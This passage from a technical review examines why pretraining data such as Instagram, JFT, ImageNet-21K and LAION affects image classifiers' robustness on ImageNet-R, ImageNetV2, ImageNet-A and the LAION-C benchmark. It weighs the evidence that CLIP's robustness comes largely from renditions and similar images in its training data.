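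They also tried pretraining on Places365, a large collection of photographs labelled by scene. Earlier research had found that networks trained on it have more units that respond to objects and fewer that respond to textures, so they might make different mistakes from networks trained on ImageNet. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the network classified 1.56% of ImageNet-A images correctly, slightly worse than without pretraining. Pretraining on another large dataset therefore doesn't always help, even when there is a plausible reason to expect it to. The experiment can't show why ImageNet-21K did better, since the two collections differ in both size and content.

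Pretraining on ImageNet-21K hardly changed error on ImageNet-R, which fell by 1.1 points, compared with 0.9 on ordinary images of the same classes. On the logit scale, the improvement was smaller on renditions (0.05) than on ordinary images (0.13). ImageNet-21K probably contains few drawings or toys because its creators gathered it in the same way as the smaller set, so the network trained on ten times as many images but probably few additional renditions.

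### The Instagram model and renditions

With Instagram pretraining, error on ImageNet-R fell from 57.5% to 24.2%, a drop of 33.3 percentage points, or 58% of the original errors. (The text of *The Many Faces of Robustness* gives the improvement as 37.5%, which doesn't follow from these figures.) With DeepAugment and AugMix instead, the same network's error was 47.9%.

Hendrycks and colleagues were reluctant to call this robustness because the training data may have contained the same kind of images as the supposedly unfamiliar test set, a problem known as domain contamination. Renditions are common on Instagram, and there is no reason to think that Facebook's researchers removed them. If the network saw thousands of cartoon dogs in training, cartoon dogs aren't a distribution shift for it. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't have access to the Instagram images, so they couldn't tell how many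 were renditions. Taori and colleagues asked the dataset's creators how common renditions were, but had no usable answer when they published.

Pretraining data can also include the test images themselves. ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A, tests whether a classifier is less confident about objects that belong to none of its classes. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved the results, but the test images came from the full ImageNet, so some of them had been in the pretraining data. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore gave the improvement less weight.

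Hendrycks and colleagues point to ImageNet-21K as a better-controlled comparison for ImageNet-R. Pretraining on it barely helped, which fits the contamination explanation but doesn't confirm it, because ImageNet-21K is also about 70 times smaller than the Instagram set and they tested it on a smaller network.

The Instagram model also improved on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, so renditions in its training data can't directly explain those gains. On ImageNet-C, corruption added about 32 points to the ordinary ResNeXt-101's error and about 23 to the Instagram model's. Accuracy on ImageNet-A more than quadrupled, though the filtering exaggerates that gain too. Training on a billion varied pictures probably taught the network something useful beyond what cartoons look like. But Instagram users also post plenty of grainy, blurred and cluttered photographs, so the training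 data may have resembled these test sets as well.

### Gains beyond standard accuracy

Extra data also makes networks more accurate on ordinary images, so Taori and colleagues checked whether the robustness gains exceeded what standard accuracy predicts. The table gives this excess, called effective robustness, on ImageNetV2. The EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network, used JFT-300M without its labels. It relied on self-training, in which a network already trained on ImageNet assigns labels to the extra images and a new network learns from those labels.

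| Network | Extra training data | Standard accuracy | Effective robustness, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 classes of the full ImageNet | 76.2% | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, four widths | Instagram | 82.7% to 85.4% | about 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | JFT-300M, without its labels | 88.3% | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| Five ResNets of different sizes | ImageNet-21K | 80.4% to 85.2% | −1.35 to −0.31 |

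These were among the best results for any technique on ImageNetV2, but the gains were small. EfficientNet-L2's accuracy fell by 7.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points the baseline predicted. Taori and colleagues concluded that training on larger datasets was the only approach that helped broadly on natural shifts, and that even a thousand times more data was far from closing the gap.

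Dataset size doesn't predict the result. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 times the usual number of images gained nothing, and all five networks with ImageNet-21K pretraining were below the baseline. Yet the network with the highest score in the table, 2.1 points above the baseline, trained on part of the same full ImageNet dataset. That network must still be slightly less accurate on ImageNetV2 than an ordinary ResNet-152, because its standard accuracy is two points lower and the baseline rises by more than a point for each point of standard accuracy.

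On ImageNet-R, the differences between datasets were much larger. Models with extra data reached an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points, and the Instagram models and EfficientNet-L2 scored highest. Several ResNets trained on ImageNet-21K or on YFCC, which has 100 million images, scored close to zero or below. It is unclear how many renditions JFT-300M contains, so contamination could explain EfficientNet-L2's result as well.

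### Experiments on the amount of data

Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on subsets of ImageNet to isolate the effect of dataset size, because existing models also differ in architecture, labels and training method. In one experiment they kept all 1,000 classes but used between half and one thirty-second of the images, or as few as about 40 per class. In the other they kept only 500, 250 or 125 classes, and tested every network on the 125 classes included in all the training sets. Networks trained on less data were less accurate, but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't change.

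This is good evidence that more images of the same kind don't make a network more robust in this range, at least on a test set so similar to ImageNet. But a random half of ImageNet has the same mix of photographs as the whole, so the experiment on images per class couldn't show what more varied pictures would do. Taori and colleagues suggest that extra data might start to help only when a network is close to its best possible accuracy on ordinary images. They couldn't test this because all their subsets were smaller than ImageNet.

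Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, pretrained a ResNet-101 with layers three times the usual width on subsets of ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned each version on ImageNet. The subsets ranged from about 1 million to 13 million images, and training ranged from 112,000 to 1.12 million steps. Error on the shifted test sets was 20 to 30% lower with the most data and longest training than with the least data and shortest training. These are relative reductions, so an error of 50% would fall to between 35% and 40%. The gains were smallest on the YouTube video frames.

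The effects of dataset size and training length depended on each other. With ImageNet-21K, the longest training gave worse results than medium-length training unless the network was trained on the full dataset, probably because it overfitted the smaller subsets. With JFT, long training often helped even on subsets of 1 million or 5 million images. Replacing a ResNet-50 with the larger network also cut error by 5 to 20%.

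Djolonga and colleagues conclude that scale improves performance on shifted data much more than it improves accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. This seems to conflict with the results from smaller subsets because the two studies measured different things. The 20 to 30% reductions are in total error, not adjusted for standard accuracy, so they don't establish any effective robustness.

### Quantity, variety or resemblance

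By 2020 there were three plausible reasons why pretraining sometimes helped: the number of images, their variety, and their resemblance to the test set. The number of images alone is the least convincing explanation, given the failures of YFCC on ImageNet-R and of the JFT-trained ResNet-101 on ImageNetV2. The number of classes doesn't predict the results either, because some networks trained on the full ImageNet were well above the baseline and others were well below it.

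Resemblance between the pretraining and test images fits the ImageNet-R results best, but an early experiment on adversarial attacks suggests that it may not explain everything. Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from their pretraining data and repeated the procedure with a smaller network. Accuracy under attack fell by only 1.04%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on having seen similar objects. However, the experiment didn't test similarity of style, which is the concern with Instagram. A network might still need to see cartoons in pretraining to recognise a cartoon, even if it can resist attacks on pictures of dogs without having seen dogs.

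The Instagram dataset is larger and more varied than ImageNet and probably contains many renditions, so size, variety and renditions could each explain the results of pretraining on it. A direct test would train the same network on equal numbers of Instagram images with and without renditions. Researchers outside Facebook couldn't run this test because they didn't have the images, and they had the same problem with CLIP a year later.

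## Image-text pretraining and the part played by training data

CLIP learned from 400 million images and the text that appeared with them on the web. Unlike the Instagram model, it could classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. This let researchers ask whether training on ImageNet caused classifiers to do so badly on unfamiliar images.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from the vectors of other texts. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, describes the task as finding which of 32,768 randomly chosen texts belongs to an image.

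Let s(i, j) be the similarity between the vectors of image i and text j, multiplied by a scaling factor. With N texts to choose from, the penalty for image i is

loss(i) = −ln [ exp(s(i, i)) / ( exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, N)) ) ]

Suppose there are three texts, and the image scores 5 with its own text and 3 and 2 with the others. The fraction is then 0.84, which is the probability the model gives to the right text, and the penalty is 0.17. Training applies the same penalty in the other direction, where the model has to find the right image for each text. Researchers call this a contrastive loss. OpenAI chose it because they found it used computing power 4 to 10 times more efficiently than training a network to produce the text from the image.

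To classify a photograph with CLIP, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP then chooses the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. CLIP can classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes if the user supplies their names, and the user can switch to other classes by changing the list.

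### The comparison with ResNet-101

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared its best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of objects from the ImageNet classes.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference, in points |
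|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Because the two models have equal standard accuracy and ResNet-101 is an ordinary ImageNet model, the last column is roughly CLIP's effective robustness. No model in Taori and colleagues' testbed came close to these figures. The highest effective robustness there was about 2 points on ImageNetV2 and 29 on ImageNet-R. CLIP classified 88.9% of renditions correctly, not far below the 92% that a ResNet-50 gets on ordinary photographs of the same classes. The gain on ImageNet-A is the least informative of the five because of how that set was filtered. Even so, the Instagram model had reached only 45.4% there.

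The earlier trend had suggested that a model's accuracy on shifted images could be predicted almost entirely from its standard accuracy. All the zero-shot CLIP models were much more accurate on shifted images than this trend predicted. Across seven natural shifts, they reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%.

Radford and colleagues had expected something like this, because a model that never trained on ImageNet can't have learned patterns that hold only in ImageNet. They noted that such a model could still rely on misleading patterns that its own training data share with the test images. They also warned that the comparison didn't prove that ImageNet training was at fault, since CLIP also differs from a ResNet-101 in its data and its use of language.

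CLIP's flexible class names brought a separate gain in accuracy. Two of the seven shifted datasets contain video frames labelled with broader classes than ImageNet's. To test an ImageNet model on the class "person", researchers have to pool its predictions for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, but they can give CLIP the name "person" directly. Using each dataset's own class names raised CLIP's accuracy by 26.9 points on one video dataset, 8.3 on the other and 2.3 on ObjectNet. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch didn't change, so class names don't explain CLIP's large gains on those three datasets.

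*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms CLIP's advantage over standard models on natural shifts but reports that CLIP generally did no better than those models on the benchmark's other tests.

### Five possible causes

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the use of language in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. Architecture was a less likely cause, because Radford and colleagues had found that CLIP models of different designs and sizes were about equally robust.

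"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" rules out training set size as the cause of CLIP's robustness by citing earlier experiments rather than running a new one. In those experiments, training on smaller subsets of ImageNet left effective robustness unchanged. This is the weakest step in the paper's argument, because CLIP's training set is about 300 times as large as ImageNet and the earlier experiments only tested sets smaller than ImageNet.

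To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and real captions. ImageNet had only labels, so they recovered the captions from Flickr, which supplies the title, description and tags of any photograph it hosts. An old release of the full ImageNet lists the web address of each of its 14 million images, and they used it to find 642,147 Flickr images in the right classes. They then kept those that were also in the standard training set and removed text with profanity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, and the text for 94% of them contains the class name.

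"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on ImageNet images and their captions, and trained the same encoder as an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels. Any difference in robustness would therefore come from the captions or the loss. The two kinds of model were about equally robust on most of the natural shifts, and both followed the usual ImageNet trend, far below OpenAI's CLIP.

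Training on captions did lower accuracy. The CLIP model reached 31.5% on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the classifier. When Fang and colleagues replaced the captions with texts made from the class labels, such as "a photo of a drake", CLIP's accuracy rose to 50.5%. The captions people write for their photographs seem to be less effective training data than plain labels, at least with this few images.

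ImageNet-Captions may be too small for a model to learn much language, so Fang and colleagues started another model with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already trained on all 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but added no effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found that models trained on ImageNet-Captions had no effective robustness, and that they typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted test sets.

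### The same robustness with little language

If captions don't make a model robust, a model trained with almost no captions should be able to match CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues tested this on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned photographs on which CLIP training produces effective robustness.

The researchers began with a network trained on the images alone with SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each picture and trains the network to give them similar vectors, so it needs neither labels nor text. They then searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes and their synonyms, and kept only the images whose text named exactly one class. This left 1.7 million images, or 11.4% of the set. The labels were crude and very unevenly spread, with 280,351 images in the largest class and one in the smallest. Finally, they trained the network to predict these labels as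 an ordinary classifier.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with images and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then ordinary classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. The experiment still relied on language to some extent, because the labels came from captions. But the second model had no text encoder and no access to the meaning of a sentence, so its robustness can't have come from understanding language. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help only indirectly, by making it easy to assemble a large and varied training set without hand labeling.

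The result also shows that models with accuracy nearly as low as that of the ImageNet-Captions models can still show robustness, since the YFCC models were only slightly more accurate and lay clearly above the ImageNet line. How far above is uncertain, because Shi and colleagues found that a baseline from ImageNet models favours models trained on other data. This doesn't affect the comparison in the table, since both of its models were trained on YFCC.

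The remaining two possible causes were the prompts and the loss. Fang and colleagues tested a trained CLIP model over a hundred times with different prompts, including some padded with random words. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Replacing some of its answers with random guesses had the same effect. To test the loss, they used three kinds of network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs alone with contrastive or related methods. These had little or no effective robustness.

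By elimination, the training images were left as the main cause. The argument is persuasive, especially because changing the images from ImageNet to YFCC produced robustness under two quite different training methods. However, it doesn't show which property of the images matters. Fang and colleagues credit the images' diversity, but a more diverse set is also more likely to contain pictures like those in the test.

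Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that adding more sources of training data doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. According to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), Nguyen and colleagues mixed image-text datasets from various sources and found that the effective robustness of the resulting models on a given test set fell between the levels reached with the individual sources. If one source gives 10 points of effective robustness on a test and another gives 2, a mixture should give something in between. A model trained on a large dataset from many sources could therefore be less robust on sketches than one trained on a smaller dataset from the one source where people post sketches. But each of Nguyen and colleagues' sources already contained several kinds of image, so their results couldn't show which kind was responsible.

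### Removing near-duplicates

The simplest form of contamination is a copy of a test image in the training data. ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and CLIP's training images all came from the web, so some overlap was likely. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, a 2023 paper led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan, tested how much such overlap mattered.

OpenAI's data were unavailable, so the team used LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They started with LAION-200M, a version without redundant images that has about 200 million pairs and produces CLIP models of comparable quality to the full set. They then removed images that closely resembled any picture in six test sets, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, which left 187 million. They expected the removed images to match the test images in content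 and style. CLIP models trained on the remaining images still did well on the shifted test sets, with only slightly lower accuracy.

CLIP's results therefore don't depend mainly on memorised copies. But the procedure could only remove images that looked like particular test images. If ImageNet-R contains a cartoon of a lighthouse, the procedure would remove a nearly identical cartoon from the training data but leave thousands of cartoons of other things, and a network could learn from those what cartoons look like.

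### Removing renditions altogether

The 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by removing renditions as a category. They needed a program to sort the 200 million images. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Pictures that kept fine surface detail counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, counted as renditions. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, counted as ambiguous. Two colleagues later relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original for 93%.

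They trained several CLIP-based classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images. They chose the best one for finding natural images and the best one for finding renditions, and set each one's confidence threshold high enough that 98% of the images it accepted from a validation set were correct. At these thresholds, each classifier missed more than half of the images it was meant to find. The resulting datasets are LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

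Based on the strict settings, renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M and at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. With looser settings, the estimates are 13.9% and 1.2%. According to the same classifiers, removing near-duplicates had reduced the share in LAION-200M only from 7.9% to 6.4%, leaving at least 11 million renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained small CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million images each. One was LAION-Natural, two had 13 or 16 million of the natural images replaced with renditions, and the last was a random sample of LAION-200M. The natural tests in the table are the ImageNet validation set, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the photographs in DomainNet, a collection that shows objects in several styles. The rendition tests are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the drawn or painted parts of DomainNet. For the cleaned versions,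 they used their classifiers to keep only clearly natural images in the natural tests and only clear renditions in the rendition tests.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests | Natural tests, cleaned | Rendition tests, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural with 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural with 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
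| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on the cleaned rendition tests as models trained on the random sample, but about as accurate on photographs. This held for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which also supports the view that size alone doesn't bring robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP does well on renditions largely because it was trained on them, and that web-scale training only appears to make models generalize to new kinds of image.

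One possible weakness is that the filter removed more than renditions. LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images, and the researchers didn't check whether some objects had become rarer in it. If dragons appear mostly in drawings, for example, removing drawings would make dragons rarer. But the sets with added renditions make this a less likely explanation. They also lack the ambiguous images, yet models trained on them did as well on rendition tests as models trained on the random sample.

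The conclusion applies to renditions, and CLIP kept its lead on photographs after the filtering. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as those trained on unfiltered LAION data, so the gains on these three benchmarks must come from something other than renditions in the training data. The source could be the greater variety of photographs on the web, or the web could contain many photographs like those in ObjectNet, which show household objects at odd angles. Such photographs are harder to filter out than drawings, so this version of the contamination question is harder to settle.

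The more natural images a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests. Some of what CLIP learned from photographs therefore carried over to drawings, although adding a few renditions was far more efficient than adding many photographs.

### Photographs in ImageNet-R

The sorting also found photographs in test sets that were supposed to have none. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the researchers labelled by hand, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous. The classifiers put the share of natural images at 3.6% on the strict setting and 9.8% on the loose one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list ImageNet-R as considerably contaminated, meaning that at least 5% of its images are of the opposite kind, but it reaches that threshold only on the loose setting. The hand count of 2.2% is probably more accurate, and that many misplaced images could change a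 model's score by about 2 points at most.

This matters little for the older results on ImageNet-R, where good and bad methods often differed by 5 points or more. The renditions in ImageNet's own training set don't seem to have mattered either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on about a million clearly natural ImageNet images and on random ImageNet samples of similar size, and found no significant difference in accuracy on any of the test sets. ImageNet-R is therefore still a fair test of unfamiliar styles for networks trained only on ImageNet, but not for CLIP.

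### What fine-tuning loses

CLIP's robustness shrinks when researchers adapt it to ImageNet. Radford and colleagues tested this by keeping the image encoder unchanged and fitting a linear classifier to its output, using labelled ImageNet training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they equate to about three years of progress, but average accuracy across the seven natural shifts fell slightly.

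| Test set | Change from zero-shot CLIP, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | +5.8 |
| YouTube-BB video frames | +0.6 |
| ImageNet-Vid video frames | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 |

Much of the gain carried over only to ImageNetV2, whose creators copied ImageNet's own collection process. The classifier had evidently learned patterns specific to ImageNet photographs. Adaptation also removed most of CLIP's effective robustness, leaving it about as robust as the best earlier models. Part of this decline came from the rise in standard accuracy, which raised the baseline prediction. A user who only needs to classify renditions would lose 4.7 points of accuracy by adapting CLIP, a meaningful drop but much smaller than the fall in effective robustness suggests.

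Radford and colleagues fitted CLIP classifiers to between 1 and 128 labelled ImageNet images per class, and CLIP's robustness advantage over older models shrank as the number of images rose. With 16 images per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate on the test sets with distribution shifts.

Fine-tuning the whole network has a similar effect. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning. *Interpreting CLIP* reports that fine-tuned CLIP models are less robust than zero-shot ones but still clearly more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet.

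This may help explain why pretraining on large labelled datasets had looked disappointing. Almost every model in Taori and colleagues' testbed had been either trained on ImageNet from the start or fine-tuned on it at the end. Some of the pretrained networks may have been more robust before fine-tuning, and Radford and colleagues urged the creators of three such families of models, including the Instagram ones, to check.

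A simple remedy recovers part of the loss. WiSE-FT, a method that Wortsman and colleagues published in 2022, keeps a copy of the network from before fine-tuning and averages the two versions parameter by parameter:

averaged parameter = (1 − α) × original parameter + α × fine-tuned parameter

Setting α to 0 gives the original network, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. If a parameter was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.4. Wortsman and colleagues found that intermediate values kept ImageNet accuracy high and gave better accuracy on the shifted sets than ordinary fine-tuning. The result is a single network of the same size, so running it takes no extra computation.

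### Coverage as a route to reliability

Training on renditions can be a sensible way to build a classifier, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat it as a flaw in the test. Someone who wants a program to recognise drawings has little reason to care whether it learned from drawings or generalised from photographs. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced 13 million of 57 million photographs with renditions, accuracy on rendition tests nearly doubled, from 22.0% to 40.5%, with no loss of accuracy on photographs. In the older ImageNet experiments, no training method improved ImageNet-R results by nearly as large a factor without new data. Fang and colleagues likewise see dataset design as a promising and neglected way to make models more reliable.

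However, this approach works only for kinds of image that the training data include, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that CLIP generalizes poorly to others. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that simple programs had classified well for decades, zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, compared with 99.75% for people. CLIP could read printed text fairly well, so the low score suggests that it had not learned digits in a way that carried over to handwriting.

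Specialised fields are likely to have similar gaps. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) tested three image-text models in six fields, including medical scans, factory inspection and aerial photographs. They used a language model to choose image corruptions to suit each field. CLIP was the most robust overall, but SigLIP, a later model from Google, did better in some of the specialised fields. ALIGN was the weakest, although it had trained on over a billion image-text pairs, more than twice as many as CLIP. The three models also differ in architecture and training loss, so the effect of their training data can't be isolated from these results.

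A high score on ImageNet-R therefore supports different predictions for different models. For a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, it suggests that the network can handle styles that were not in its training data, and might handle other new styles too. For CLIP, it mainly shows that the model can handle drawings, toys and paintings. A hospital that wants to know whether CLIP can read its scans learns very little from this score, and would do better to test the model on those scans.

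## What the tests measure on current models

Web-scale training causes the same problem for ImageNet-C as for ImageNet-R. Noise and blur were rare in the ImageNet training images, but image collections gathered from the web contain many grainy, blurry and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar damage, because the model may have been trained on images with the same damage. They built a replacement, also called LAION-C, from six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web.

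### Is ImageNet-C still unfamiliar?

An initial search of LAION-400M, the public collection of image-text pairs, used the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas, and easily found similar pictures. This shows that such pictures exist in the training data, but not how common they are or how much a model learns from them.

Li and colleagues also found that models did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, and they take this as a sign that LAION-C is less familiar. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because they chose distortions that existing models struggled with and set the highest level of distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance. A picture can also be hard because most of the object is hidden, even if a model has often seen pictures like it.

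Finally, they measured the distance between datasets with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a network computes for two sets of images. For a single feature, it is

FID = (difference between the two averages)² + (difference between the two spreads)²

and the full formula extends this to all the features together. Using features from a CLIP-trained network, they got a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on whether a model classifies the images correctly. But it compares whole collections, and a model can learn from a small part of one. If one LAION image in a thousand had a glitch effect, that would be 400,000 examples, which would hardly change the average.

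All three comparisons make it plausible that web-scraped training data resembles ImageNet-C more than LAION-C, but none shows that this resemblance caused the high scores on ImageNet-C. Researchers could test this by training CLIP on a version of LAION without blurred, noisy and compressed images, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained it on a version without renditions.

### Six artificial distortions

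Each distortion has five levels, as in ImageNet-C.

| Distortion | What the software does | At the mildest and strongest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar average colour | tile size 4 to 28 |
| Glitched | shifts regions sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes | 224 to 60 columns of strokes |
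| Geometric Shapes | covers the image with overlapping squares, circles and stars | 62% to 93% of the object hidden |
| Stickers | pastes on small patches from other photographs | 66% to 92% of the object hidden |
| Luminance Checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | brightness changed by 50 to as much as 255 |

Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so that people could take the same test. They picked 273 validation photographs per broad class, leaving out any that also showed an object from another class. Applying six distortions at five levels each gives about 131,000 images. Random guessing is right 6.25% of the time.

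The study tested 58 vision models, then GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of 48,000 images. For the human comparison, 19 students sat in a dark room and saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Each student did 600 trials, for a total of 11,400, and earned a bonus for high scores. They had practised beforehand on distortions that weren't in the test.

The table gives average accuracy over the five levels. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers, and the ResNet-50 is a modern version trained only on ImageNet.

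| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% |
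| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or exceed the best human observers, which is true on average. The models' lead comes entirely from three distortions, two that hide the object and one that changes brightness. On the other three, the best person and the best model are within five points of each other, and people beat every model on the strongest level of Vertical Lines. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so about six people took each test, and the 55.2% for the "best person" combines the scores of different people.

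The models probably score higher partly because they use the background. At the strongest level, stickers hide 92% of the object, but strips of sky or grass may still be visible. Li and colleagues also suggest that EVA learned to cope with hidden objects by filling in missing parts of pictures during pretraining. BEiT-v2 doesn't fit this explanation well. It trained in a similar way, but its larger version scored 43.8% on Stickers and only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

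To compare the mistakes of people and models, they used error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right on 60% of images. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of images. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. κ between people and the newer models was at most about 0.45, in the same range as for older models. So the newer models have become much more accurate on distorted images, but their mistakes aren't noticeably more like people's. The experiment can't show how consistent people are with each other, because no two participants saw the same images.

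### Can anyone solve LAION-C?

Low scores would mean little if the distortions had destroyed all the useful information. To check, Li and colleagues gave a large CLIP-based vision transformer further training on over 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on Glitched. On the strongest level of Vertical Lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. (The paper gives conflicting starting figures for Geometric Shapes and Stickers, so the gains on those two are uncertain.)

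Most of the images can therefore be classified, at least by a network retrained on similar images. The strongest Stickers level is an exception, as the retrained network got only 14.3% right. Retraining a network is a more careful check than Hendrycks and Dietterich made for the highest severities of ImageNet-C, although the network may have used cues that a person wouldn't.

### How much the new ranking differs

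LAION-C separates some models that score similarly on ordinary photographs. Two versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had standard accuracies of 87.6% and 88.6%, but on LAION-C the larger scored 54.8% and the smaller 42.3%. Both started with CLIP training on LAION data, so the gap is some evidence that size still helps with unfamiliar distortions, though their later training differed slightly.

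Pretraining on LAION doesn't guarantee a good score. A base-size vision transformer pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%, while one pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored 47.1%, though their standard accuracy was almost the same. The ImageNet-21K model also cuts images into smaller patches, which may matter more than its training data.

ImageNet-C can still help in choosing between models, though it may no longer show how they handle unfamiliar damage. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on it and the newer test had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means that about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both tests.

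GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and later models may do much better. *Back to Source* (2026) uses the distortions for another purpose, to test methods that let a model adapt to unfamiliar images while in use.

### What corruption does inside CLIP

Even if CLIP has seen plenty of blur and noise in training, both still reduce its accuracy. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, looked for the cause in the vectors that CLIP's image encoder produces. They measured how far apart the classes are:

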